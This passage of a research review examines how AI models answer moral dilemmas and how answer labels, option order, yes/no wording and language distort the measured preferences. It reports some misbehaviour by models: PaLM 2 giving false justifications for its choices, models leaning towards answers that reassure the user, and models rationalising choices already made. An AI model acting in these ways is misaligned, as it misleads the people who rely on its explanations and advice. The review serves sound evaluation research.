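A program generated 50,000 random scenarios, but GPT-4 received only 10,000 of them because of the cost. Takemoto then estimated how much each attribute changed a group's chance of being spared, averaging over the other attributes. For example, if a model spares the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25%, the effect of being in the larger group is 0.5.

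GPT-4 favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and people who obeyed the law over those who broke it, and its preferences were stronger than people's. GPT-3.5 also favoured larger groups and humans, and it favoured women over men. Llama 2 favoured larger groups and people of higher status, and it preferred passengers to pedestrians. PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people and people of lower status. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had sacrificed the larger group, it often replied, wrongly, that fewer people would die.

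The following year, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical preferences. When they changed only the option labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave no usable answer or almost always chose (B), and nearly all of its preferences reversed. A model that always picks (B) should show no preferences if the options are properly balanced, so Oh and Demberg checked how the program had built the scenarios and found that the options were not balanced.

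### How a habit becomes a preference

Suppose four scenarios each set five people against two, and Case 1 saves the five in three of them. A model that always answers "Case 1", regardless of content, saves the larger group three times out of four and appears to value saving more lives. A model that always answers "Case 2" saves the larger group only once and appears not to, although the number of people affects neither model's answers.

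The real data had the same three-to-one split. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086. The other personal attributes were just as uneven, some in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a model that ignored the content would spare each group, calculated from Oh and Demberg's counts, first for the original data and then for the data they rebalanced.

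| Group spared | Always "Case 1", original data | Always "Case 2", original data | Always "Case 1", rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group over smaller | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| Humans over pets | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Young over old | 24% | 76% | 50% |
| Higher status over lower | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Fit over less fit | 74% | 26% | 49% |
| Women over men | 25% | 75% | 49% |

The more strongly a model favours one label, the larger the false effect this creates. Under the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its usable answers, which would create an effect of only about 0.03 if it favoured Case 1 equally in every kind of scenario. When the options were labelled with letters, it chose (B) almost every time, and the effects approached 0.5.

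PaLM 2's unusual preferences look much like the "Case 2" column. It favoured humans, women, less fit people, smaller groups and people of lower status, and a bias towards Case 2 would push it in all five directions. Its false explanations would then be justifications generated for a choice based on the label. This is a conjecture, because Oh and Demberg did not retest PaLM 2, but it would explain the results without assuming an odd moral outlook.

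Rebalancing the data removed some preferences and left others. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and most of their effects fell close to zero. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B kept clear preferences on several attributes, though many differed from those Takemoto reported.

### Sixteen forms of one question

With balanced data, Oh and Demberg asked four open models about each scenario in sixteen forms. They wrote eight versions of the prompt and used each one with "Case" labels and with letters. Some versions changed the order of the options or of the labels, and others changed the punctuation between sections or turned an instruction into a question. The study also included a control in which one option killed the pedestrians and the other killed nobody.

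| Model | Dilemmas: same answer in all 16 forms | Controls: right answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 27.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.28% | 22.85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.61% | 64.52% |

Agreement across sixteen forms is a strict standard. A model that matched its original answer 90% of the time on each of the other fifteen, independently, would be unanimous on only 21% of the scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B changed an average of 16.4% of its original answers when the prompt kept the "Case" labels and 25.4% when it used letters. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not measure how often answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. Putting two vertical bars between sections changed 10.9% of Llama 3.1's answers, so chance alone probably changes no more than about that share.

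Two of the versions may not be equivalent to the original. One asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which is a different question. The other printed Case 2 before Case 1, which changed 36.7% of Llama 3.1's answers, but that order is probably rare in training data. Excluding these two versions would make the model look steadier.

Flip rates also differ widely between attributes, which the 12.61% figure doesn't show. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg tested about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They counted a flip unless the answer to the original prompt matched the answers to an altered prompt under both sets of labels. Guessing would produce a flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of the choices between humans and pets and 22% of the choices between more lives and fewer. The rates were 45% for social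 status, 59% for both age and fitness, and 70% for gender. Without the version that reverses the order of the labels, the rates for humans versus pets and more versus fewer lives fall to about 10% and 14%.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. The controls partly support this. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 99% of the controls with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain its failures on the dilemmas. Llama 2 7B averaged 51% on the controls with letters, no better than guessing, so we can infer almost nothing about its values from its answers to the dilemmas.

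The larger model's flips may reflect a lack of preference on some attributes rather than poor reasoning. Someone who thinks sex is irrelevant to who should live, but must choose between a man and a woman, can only choose arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice may well follow the label. Takemoto notes that the equality norms in documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights oppose preferring one sex in these choices, so an impartial model would have a flip rate near chance on gender. This explanation works less well for age, on which people have clear preferences and the model wavered almost as much.

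The format makes this hard to settle because it offers no way to say that neither option is better. Takemoto reports that many people facing similar dilemmas chose a neutral option when they had one. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused to choose in most scenarios, so both studies left it out. Oh and Demberg think its refusals were the best response.

### Telling position from label

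A model that seems to favour one answer may instead favour its position in the list or the letter attached to it. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used three swaps to separate these preferences in twelve models, with cases from MoralChoice. The table applies the swaps to the case of the terminally ill mother who asks for help to die.

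| Version | First line | Second line | Verdict if the model always picks the first line | Verdict if it always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Refuse | B. Assist | Refuse | Assist |
| Texts swapped | A. Assist | B. Refuse | Assist | Refuse |
| Letters swapped | B. Refuse | A. Assist | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lines swapped | B. Assist | A. Refuse | Assist | Assist |

A model that tends to pick the option in a certain position, such as the first, will keep its verdict if only the letters are swapped, and one that tends to pick a certain letter will keep its verdict if each option moves together with its letter. A researcher who runs only one of these tests may therefore mistake either habit for a consistent verdict.

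Llama 2 13B kept its verdict on 90.0% of the hard cases when the two option lines swapped places, but on only 18.7% when just the texts swapped and 10.7% when just the letters did, because it tended to choose B regardless of the text beside it. Gemma 2B kept 88.2% when the letters swapped but only 31.9% when the texts did. Random choices would match about 50% of the time on each swap, so scores far below that are a sign of a fixed habit. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, kept at least 85% of their verdicts on the hard cases under every swap, and more than 99% on the clear ones.

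Habits of this kind matter more when the content gives a model less to go on. Mistral 7B, for instance, kept over 95% of its verdicts on clear cases under every swap, but between 51% and 86% on hard ones. The average of the twelve models, after a correction for both habits, was 84.8% on clear cases and 60.7% on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate the corrected score as

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\tau_s\,(1-\alpha D_s)$$

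Here *τ<sub>s</sub>* is the share of verdicts that stay the same under swap *s*, and *α* is set at 0.1 to keep the adjustment small. *D<sub>s</sub>* combines estimates of the two habits, and these estimates come from the divergence between a model's scores on the different swaps. For the letter swap, *D<sub>s</sub>* is the label estimate minus the position estimate.

That sign seems to be reversed. A position habit inflates the score on the letter swap, and the formula as printed then raises the score further. The small *α* limits this error, but it also keeps the corrected score close to the plain average of the three swaps. A model that always answered B, and so had no moral consistency, would still score about a third. The raw scores on the separate swaps are more informative than the corrected one.

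Averaging over the four versions in the table is a simpler remedy. Each habit produces two verdicts for assisting and two for refusing, so its effect cancels out and leaves the model's stance. The marginal action likelihood of Scherrer and colleagues is based on the same reasoning, although their forms varied the order of the options without separating it from the letters. A model with either habit has a stance of 50%, like Model X in the earlier example, and only a consistency score can distinguish this from real indecision.

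Researchers can also remove the letter labels. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeat the action it preferred instead of naming a letter, its consistency on hard cases rose from an average of 53.9% to 71.6%. Replacing A and B with C and D raised consistency on hard cases to 68.8% but lowered it on clear ones from 78.3% to 43.0%, so changing the letters only replaces one bias with another. Repeating the option doesn't remove the labels when the options are "yes" and "no", which have their own bias.

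Examples in the prompt also help, even arbitrary ones. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that four such examples cut the order flips of their small Gemma 4 model on hard cases from 14.3% to 4.3%. Their comparisons of written arguments also suggest that larger models are less sensitive to order. Reversing the order changed the preference of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in 16.6% of the pairs that people found nearly equal and in 2.6% of the pairs on which people strongly preferred one side. The small model's figures were 35.1% and 22.7%.

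## Do yes/no questions hide a settled judgment?

"Yes" and "no" are answer labels too, and a model can favour one of them just as it can favour the letter B. This bias is harder to detect because the words also carry meaning. Someone who asks a chatbot "Should I tell her?" and gets a "no" can't know whether "Should I keep it from her?" would also have got a "no". The two answers would contradict each other, and they might come from a model with no view or from one with a steady view that the yes/no format distorts.

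### The same dilemmas for people and models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' answers with people's in four studies. The first study put 22 cases to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other thirteen, including one about medically assisted suicide, were moral dilemmas that set a moral rule against the option with the best overall results.

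The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal harm from acting. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't explain the preference, since it would favour inaction only where acting broke a rule.

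The preference also appeared in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that does many people good. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on as before. A model that leans towards both altruism and inaction would produce this pattern, because the two leanings favour the same choice when altruism requires no action and opposite choices when it does.

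In most yes/no questions about what to do, "no" also means doing nothing, so a tendency to say "no" looks like a tendency not to act. Cheung and colleagues separated the two in their second study, with 474 new participants, by rewording the dilemmas. 404 Media illustrates the idea with the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call.

| "Do you leave the call to help?" | "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" | What the pair means |
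|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | You help, whichever way the question runs |
| No | Yes | You stay on the call, whichever way the question runs |
| No | No | The answers contradict each other and lean towards "no" |
| Yes | Yes | The answers contradict each other and lean towards "yes" |

Most of the models leaned towards "no", so rewording the question reversed their advice. People did not share this bias, and in a preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only model without it. The second row of the table could reflect omission bias or a considered view that the call matters more. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the situation as well as the question. For example, the call could start while you are already sitting with your roommate, so that helping becomes the passive option.

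The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole and found both biases again. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Some of the models' gap may come from a tendency to reassure the user. 404 Media describes questions of the form "Am I the asshole for doing X?" and "Am I the asshole if I don't do X?", and answering "no" to both clears the person who asks. Reassurance can't be the whole explanation, because the yes/no bias also appeared in the second study's dilemmas, which did not ask the model to judge the user.

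### Where the bias comes from

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only its initial training on text, the second was fine-tuned (trained further) to be a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes/no biases while the other two did not. Centaur was fine-tuned too, so fine-tuning in itself doesn't create the biases, but something in the training for chat apparently does.

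Maier blames the common practice of training models to give replies that people rate highly. This is plausible because a rater who sees one reply to one question cannot tell that the model would have recommended the opposite if the question had been reversed, so the training never penalises the contradiction.

However, the evidence comes from a single model family, and the comparison can't show which part of the chat training causes the bias. A model without chat training might also lack the bias simply because it is indecisive, as Model Y would.

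### Three things in the word "no"

Cheung and colleagues found that models' answers drift towards "no". Huang (2026) investigated the cause in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. When a question ends with "answer yes or no", the word "no" denies what the question proposes, has its own frequency in the training data, and is the last option. Any of these could cause the drift, and repeating the question can't show which, because all three coincide every time.

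The repeat-run figures given earlier for Luna and the Claude models come from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, an expanded version of the study. It covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model may reason before answering. Huang sent them 1,353,104 requests, each in a fresh conversation at a temperature of 1. The requests used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The dilemmas include a lifeboat, a ransom, an assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. In each, one option has better overall results and the other follows a moral rule.

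To separate the three attractions, Huang changed features of the question one at a time and then in every combination, a design called crossing.

| What changes | From | To | What this separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb | Do you approve…? | Do you oppose…? | The course the model prefers from the answer it prefers |
| The printed order | Answer yes or no | Answer no or yes | The word from its position |
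| The meaning of the labels | A for yes, B for no | A for no, B for yes | Denial from the label that expresses it |

With letters as labels, the three changes give eight forms of each question. A model that always picks B will affirm in four of them and deny in four, and a model that always denies will pick each letter four times. The letter and line swaps of Zhou and colleagues follow the same logic, but these changes also cover the difference between affirming and denying, which a choice between "refuse" and "assist" doesn't involve.

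### Recovering the stance

Take one dilemma and one pair of questions, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let *p₊* be the probability that the model sides with the course that has the better results when "yes" expresses that choice, and *p₋* the same probability when "no" expresses it. Two numbers then summarise the pair:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The first, *z*, is the model's stance, from −1 if it always follows the rule to +1 if it always chooses the action with better results. The second, *b*, is the effect of the yes/no form, negative if the model leans towards "no" and positive if it leans towards "yes". Four invented respondents illustrate both numbers.

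| Respondent | *p₊* | *p₋* | Stance *z* | Pull *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours the better results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leans that way, but also towards "no" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Answers "no" to everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the pull distinguishes the respondent who always answers "no" from the one who tosses a coin, just as the consistency score distinguished Models X and Y. The pull, *b*, is the average number of "yes" answers per pair, minus one, because a consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions.

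Repeating the pair with the options in the opposite order splits *b* into a bias toward the word "no" and a bias toward the last option. These biases add together when "no" comes last and oppose each other when it comes first, so half the sum of the two results is the word bias and half the difference is the position bias.

In the first version of Huang's study, Claude Haiku had a pull of −0.86 in the usual order, with "no" printed last. The word accounted for −0.53 of this and the position for −0.33. Printing "no" first would reverse the position effect and reduce the pull to −0.20. Claude Sonnet's pull was −0.32, with −0.14 from the word and −0.18 from the position, so it would be +0.04 in the reversed order. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had pulls of less than 0.04 in either direction. The Claude models favoured the last option, whereas surveys find that people tend to favour the first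 option on a written list.

Huang also gave Sonnet the questions exactly as Cheung and colleagues had worded them. Its pull was then only −0.12, and averaging over the two option orders brought it to +0.01, so most of the bias on that wording came from option order. Effects on individual dilemmas were larger, some as large as 0.5, but they ran in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

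### Why the form matters most near a tie

A strong moral preference should be able to overcome an attraction to a word, while a weak one may not. Huang expresses this with a formula that links the stance to the yes/no answer:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's stance on the dilemma, on the same scale from −1 to +1, but estimated from numerical ratings that involve no "yes" or "no". The susceptibility *m* measures how far the form of the question shifts the model along that scale. The smaller *s* is, the more sharply the answer changes as the stance moves past the tie at 0. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

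Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. On a dilemma where the model is exactly torn, *θ* is 0 and the two forms of the question give σ(2) and σ(−2), or 0.88 and 0.12. The model would approve of the action in one form and reject it in the other. On a dilemma where *θ* is 0.8, the forms give σ(10) and σ(6), both almost 1, so the same susceptibility has almost no effect on the answers.

| Stance *θ* | Probability of siding with better results, "yes" form | Same, "no" form | Pull *b* |
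|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two forms produce opposite majority verdicts only when *θ* lies between −*m* and *m*, which here means within 0.2 of a tie. For a less decisive model, with the same *m* but an *s* of 0.5, the pull is only 0.20 at a tie but still 0.11 at a stance of 0.8. Its answers shift less near a tie, but they shift over a wider range of dilemmas.

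As the formula predicts, the gaps between paired questions in Huang's data are wide where a model is close to a tie and almost zero where it strongly favors one side. This fits the earlier finding that habits of choosing a particular letter or position matter more in hard cases than in clear ones. A susceptible model can therefore look robust on average over a fixed set of dilemmas because few of them are hard for it.

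Three models had small average pulls for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was robust: 17 of 18 dilemmas were near its tie, and its susceptibility to the answer word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash had just three dilemmas near its tie, and the fit suggests that a pull towards the word "no" and a pull towards the first position offset each other. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that its answers give almost no information about its susceptibility.

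*s* measures something other than the temperature setting. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, and *s* still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models whose answer probabilities Huang could read directly, *s* roughly halved when the models reasoned first, with the sampling temperature unchanged.

### What the larger study found

One Claude model in the expanded study had a contrast of −0.91 between the two forms, close to the theoretical limit. A consistent respondent gives one "yes" per pair of questions, but this model averaged 0.09, or about one "yes" in every 22 answers. It usually answered "no" both to questions about approving of an action and to questions about opposing it. Answers to only one form would therefore suggest a strong moral objection or a strong moral endorsement, depending on the verb in the question. Almost all of the contrast came from the printed word and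 its position, and very little from a preference for denial itself.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the reverse problem. Its contrast on yes/no questions was only −0.08, so an audit that balanced "approve" against "oppose" would have passed it. When letters replaced the words, Huang found a pull of +0.42 towards whichever letter meant "yes". In a yes/no question, an attraction to affirming and an attraction to the word "no" can cancel each other out.

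This result changed one of Huang's conclusions. The first version of the paper had reported that the pull towards affirming or denying was about zero in every frontier model. Luna's pull may also depend on how the question changes. The main experiment only replaced "approve" with "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, Luna's pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with margins of error that included zero. The model may handle the verb "oppose" badly, which would be a narrower fault than a general tendency to say yes.

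### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason usually reduced large pulls, though unevenly. Contrasts moved towards zero by 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the pull of the position from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the pull of the word in place. GPT-5.4 mini got worse with a little reasoning, from +0.01 to +0.19, then partly recovered to +0.11 with more. Luna's contrast stayed flat while its hidden pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22.

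Some of the comparisons involve little actual reasoning. With reasoning set to low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests, Claude Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. If "low reasoning" has no effect on a bias, that may only be because the model didn't reason.

Reasoning also changed some of the models' stances. Between no reasoning and high reasoning, the average rating shifted towards the course of action with better results by 0.19 for both GPT-5.4 mini and Luna, and by 0.10 for GPT-5.5. The Claude models' averages barely moved. So for the GPT models, the settled judgment that careful questioning recovers depends on how much the model reasons, and the data don't show whether the judgment with or without reasoning should count as the model's own.

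### Ratings and free text

Evidence that a steady stance lies behind the yes/no answers has to come from questions that don't use "yes" and "no". Huang asked for ratings in 24 equivalent forms, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the end of the scale that meant "acceptable", the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and whether the model rated the action or its alternative. Each rating came from a separate conversation, so any agreement between them had to come from the model rather than the setup.

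The forms agreed well. A model's stance on a given dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across them, while its stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points on a scale two points wide. Most of the remaining variation came from the form. Chance differences between identical requests accounted for only about 10% of it in the median configuration, so repeating one wording many times would have made the ratings look more precise than they are, and would not have shown whether a verdict holds in another format.

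Smaller models did worse, and their problems resembled those of Models X and Y. The first version of the study included Qwen3.6-35B, an open model whose ratings varied by 0.40 across the forms, or 0.18 with reasoning. Another small model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, looked fairly consistent, but only because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale.

Huang also had the models write in their own words what they would do, without giving them options. Judges from two model families then sorted 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. The judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same one. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings (1 is perfect) and correlated equally well with the stances Huang had recovered from the balanced yes/no questions.

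This agreement is the best evidence that yes/no questions hide a fairly settled judgment, though the two measures can still disagree on individual cases. A correlation of 0.87 means that one measure accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the other. It also reflects how a model orders the dilemmas more than where it switches from one verdict to the other, so a model could rank them identically in ratings and in free text but decide differently on those near the middle. Gemini 3 Flash was a marked exception to this agreement in the first version, where its ratings and free choices had a correlation of only 0.31.

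### Can a consistent person answer "no" twice?

The method assumes that anyone who doesn't approve of an action opposes it. But a person with no view on an assisted suicide could truthfully answer "no" both when asked if they approve of it and when asked if they oppose it. The formula would record these answers as a bias, even though they accurately express indifference.

Huang concedes that yes/no answers can't fully rule out indifference, but argues against it on several grounds. The most persuasive is that the pull towards "no" collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced the words, whereas an indifferent respondent should deny both questions whatever the labels are. Indifference also doesn't explain why the pull towards "no" was more than ten times as strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as in GPT-5.4 mini, when nearly all the dilemmas were close to a tie for both Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.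 The high rate of clear decisions in free text is weaker evidence, because at least one of the prompts began with "You must decide".

The study is also narrow. All the dilemmas are familiar from published research, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. Refusals on two stories about a vet left at most 18 dilemmas for each comparison. Huang varied the question but kept every story's text fixed, so the study doesn't test whether a stance would survive retellings like those in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, which flipped about a quarter of verdicts. The stance Huang recovers is stable across ways of asking, but that doesn't settle whether it amounts to an attitude.

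### Agreeing with whatever the question proposes

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which researchers call acquiescence bias and put at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for it in GPT-4o and four open models, using classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A typical item gave the model a contract clause and asked it to choose between "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

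In English, turning the choice into a yes/no question made all five models reject the first description more often. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes/no version. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but he found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

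Braun's own counts don't support the last part. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means calling the clause valid. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so to be consistent it should have answered "no" to the disagreement question equally often, but it did so 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. Braun saw an increase because he compared the "no" answers with the neutral choices of the second option, which have the opposite meaning.

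A check similar to Huang's is to add up the "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A consistent model would give 3,394 in total. GPT-4o gave 3,335, which is almost exactly balanced, and the other four models gave between 682 and 1,020 too many. On this pair of questions, four models leaned towards "yes" and none leaned towards "no", which is closer to human acquiescence than Braun's conclusion suggests.

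The models consistently rejected the proposed description more often than in the neutral version. This may be because the neutral version always listed that description first, and a preference for the first option would have inflated its count. The study shows that the format also changes answers to non-moral questions, but it is poor evidence for a universal bias toward "no".

### Omission bias in both versions of a dilemma

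Omission bias needs a different test, because someone who stays on the call in both versions of the roommate question may have good reasons. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the situation so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions. In one case, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them.

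A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, and a driver who objects to killing it should give the opposite answers. A driver who answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so the two answers have only inaction in common. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

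They built 218 pairs of this kind from the hard cases in MoralChoice and tested eight models. The table gives their results. The final column, calculated from these results, is the share of double "yes" answers minus the share of double "no" answers, which is the same quantity as Huang's *b*.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both | Pull *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
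| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | −0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | −0.25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | −0.19 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | +0.16 |

In each of the three open families, the larger model showed less omission bias. Cheung and colleagues traced the bias to chat training in the Llama family. Both Llama models here had chat training, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than four, so chat training doesn't by itself determine the size of the bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias but contradicted itself more often than the larger Llama and Qwen models, because it tended to intervene in both versions.

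Huang's analysis exposes a weakness in the design, which is that "no" is the passive answer in both versions of every case. A model with no particular preference for inaction but a strong one for the word "no" would give the same double "no" as a model that preferred to do nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that omission bias is more than an artifact of wording, but their figures can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". A third question about the friend who is about to act, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help separate them by making "yes" the passive answer.

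The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues picked the cases. They had one model answer each case as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the cases on which at least two of these characters firmly preferred opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models gave a double "no" on about 30% of the kept cases and about 12% of the rejected ones. Huang's formula would predict this if models are close to a tie on the cases where the characters disagree.

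Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. Asking the model to think step by step helped, as did asking it to state the relevant moral principle before applying it. Both prompts increased the share of consistent answers, but they also produced more double "yes" answers. The other two made the bias worse. One asked the model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and the other asked it to imagine the reversed version of the case before answering. Lee and colleagues think a model that commits to inaction early may use its later reasoning to justify that choice. They think stating a principle first can lead it to the same outcome in both versions, which means answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

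## Does the same model judge differently in different languages?

Models often judge the same moral case differently in different languages. When researchers compared models' verdicts case by case across two languages, about a fifth changed. That is more than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floors, but the researchers who compared languages didn't measure a noise floor themselves.

The cause is harder to establish. A model may understand Hindi less well than English, or the translator may have altered the story. The model may also have learned different norms from text in different languages, and the word for "wrong" may be stronger in some languages than in others.

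### Early studies

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave models the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists designed for people. The respondent reads a dilemma, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, gives a verdict, and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. A consideration that appeals to principles such as justice or individual rights earns 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth.

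GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B answered nine dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Swahili, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT also answered in Hindi. Each model answered each dilemma in 48 orderings per language. ChatGPT scored 48 in English, 45 in Chinese and 42 in Russian, but 26 in Hindi, which is no better than picking considerations at random. GPT-4 stayed above 40 in every language.

All three models would hire a minority candidate in a prejudiced town, whatever the language, but their verdicts varied widely on whether students should occupy a building to protest against the Vietnam War. GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored well on the test of moral reasoning in Russian, yet their Russian verdicts differed most from those in other languages. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that this is because Russian text reflects the values of a society far from English-speaking countries on the World Values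 Survey's cultural map. However, ChatGPT's Russian and English verdicts were similar, which counts against that idea.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) put 6,500 self-driving-car dilemmas to 12 models in ten languages, using the Moral Machine website's own translations. They randomised which outcome came first, which guards against the imbalance that distorted Takemoto's results. The models' preferences varied with the language and often differed from people's. Llama 3, for instance, preferred to save fewer lives.

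Only seven of the 12 models answered reliably enough to analyse. Overall, 1% of the English sessions contained an unusable or blocked answer, against 38% of the Arabic ones and 30% of the Korean and Portuguese ones. Some models replied with Korean or Chinese characters instead of "1" or "2". If a model struggles to follow the instructions in a language, its valid answers are weak evidence that it makes different moral judgements in that language.

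*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compares 19 models with 40 million human responses, in over 100 languages. Most of the models matched human preferences poorly, but they did no worse in languages with little training text than in languages with a lot. This doesn't show that a model's verdicts agreed across languages, because it could favour the young in Spanish and the old in Swahili and match local opinion equally badly in both.

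### The English advantage

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested whether models judge best in English only because English speakers wrote the answer keys. They ran 13 open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of cases had verdicts from English speakers and another had verdicts from Chinese speakers, and software translated both into the other languages. A third set, UniMoral, has verdicts that people gave separately in each of the six languages.

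The table shows the average score of the 13 models on three of the collections, calculated from Farid and colleagues' results for each model. The score is a weighted F1, which is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the human verdicts and about 0.5 for tossing a coin when the two answers are equally common.

| Whose verdicts are the answer key | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Russian | Spanish |
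|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers (everyday morality) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chinese speakers | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Speakers of each language | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

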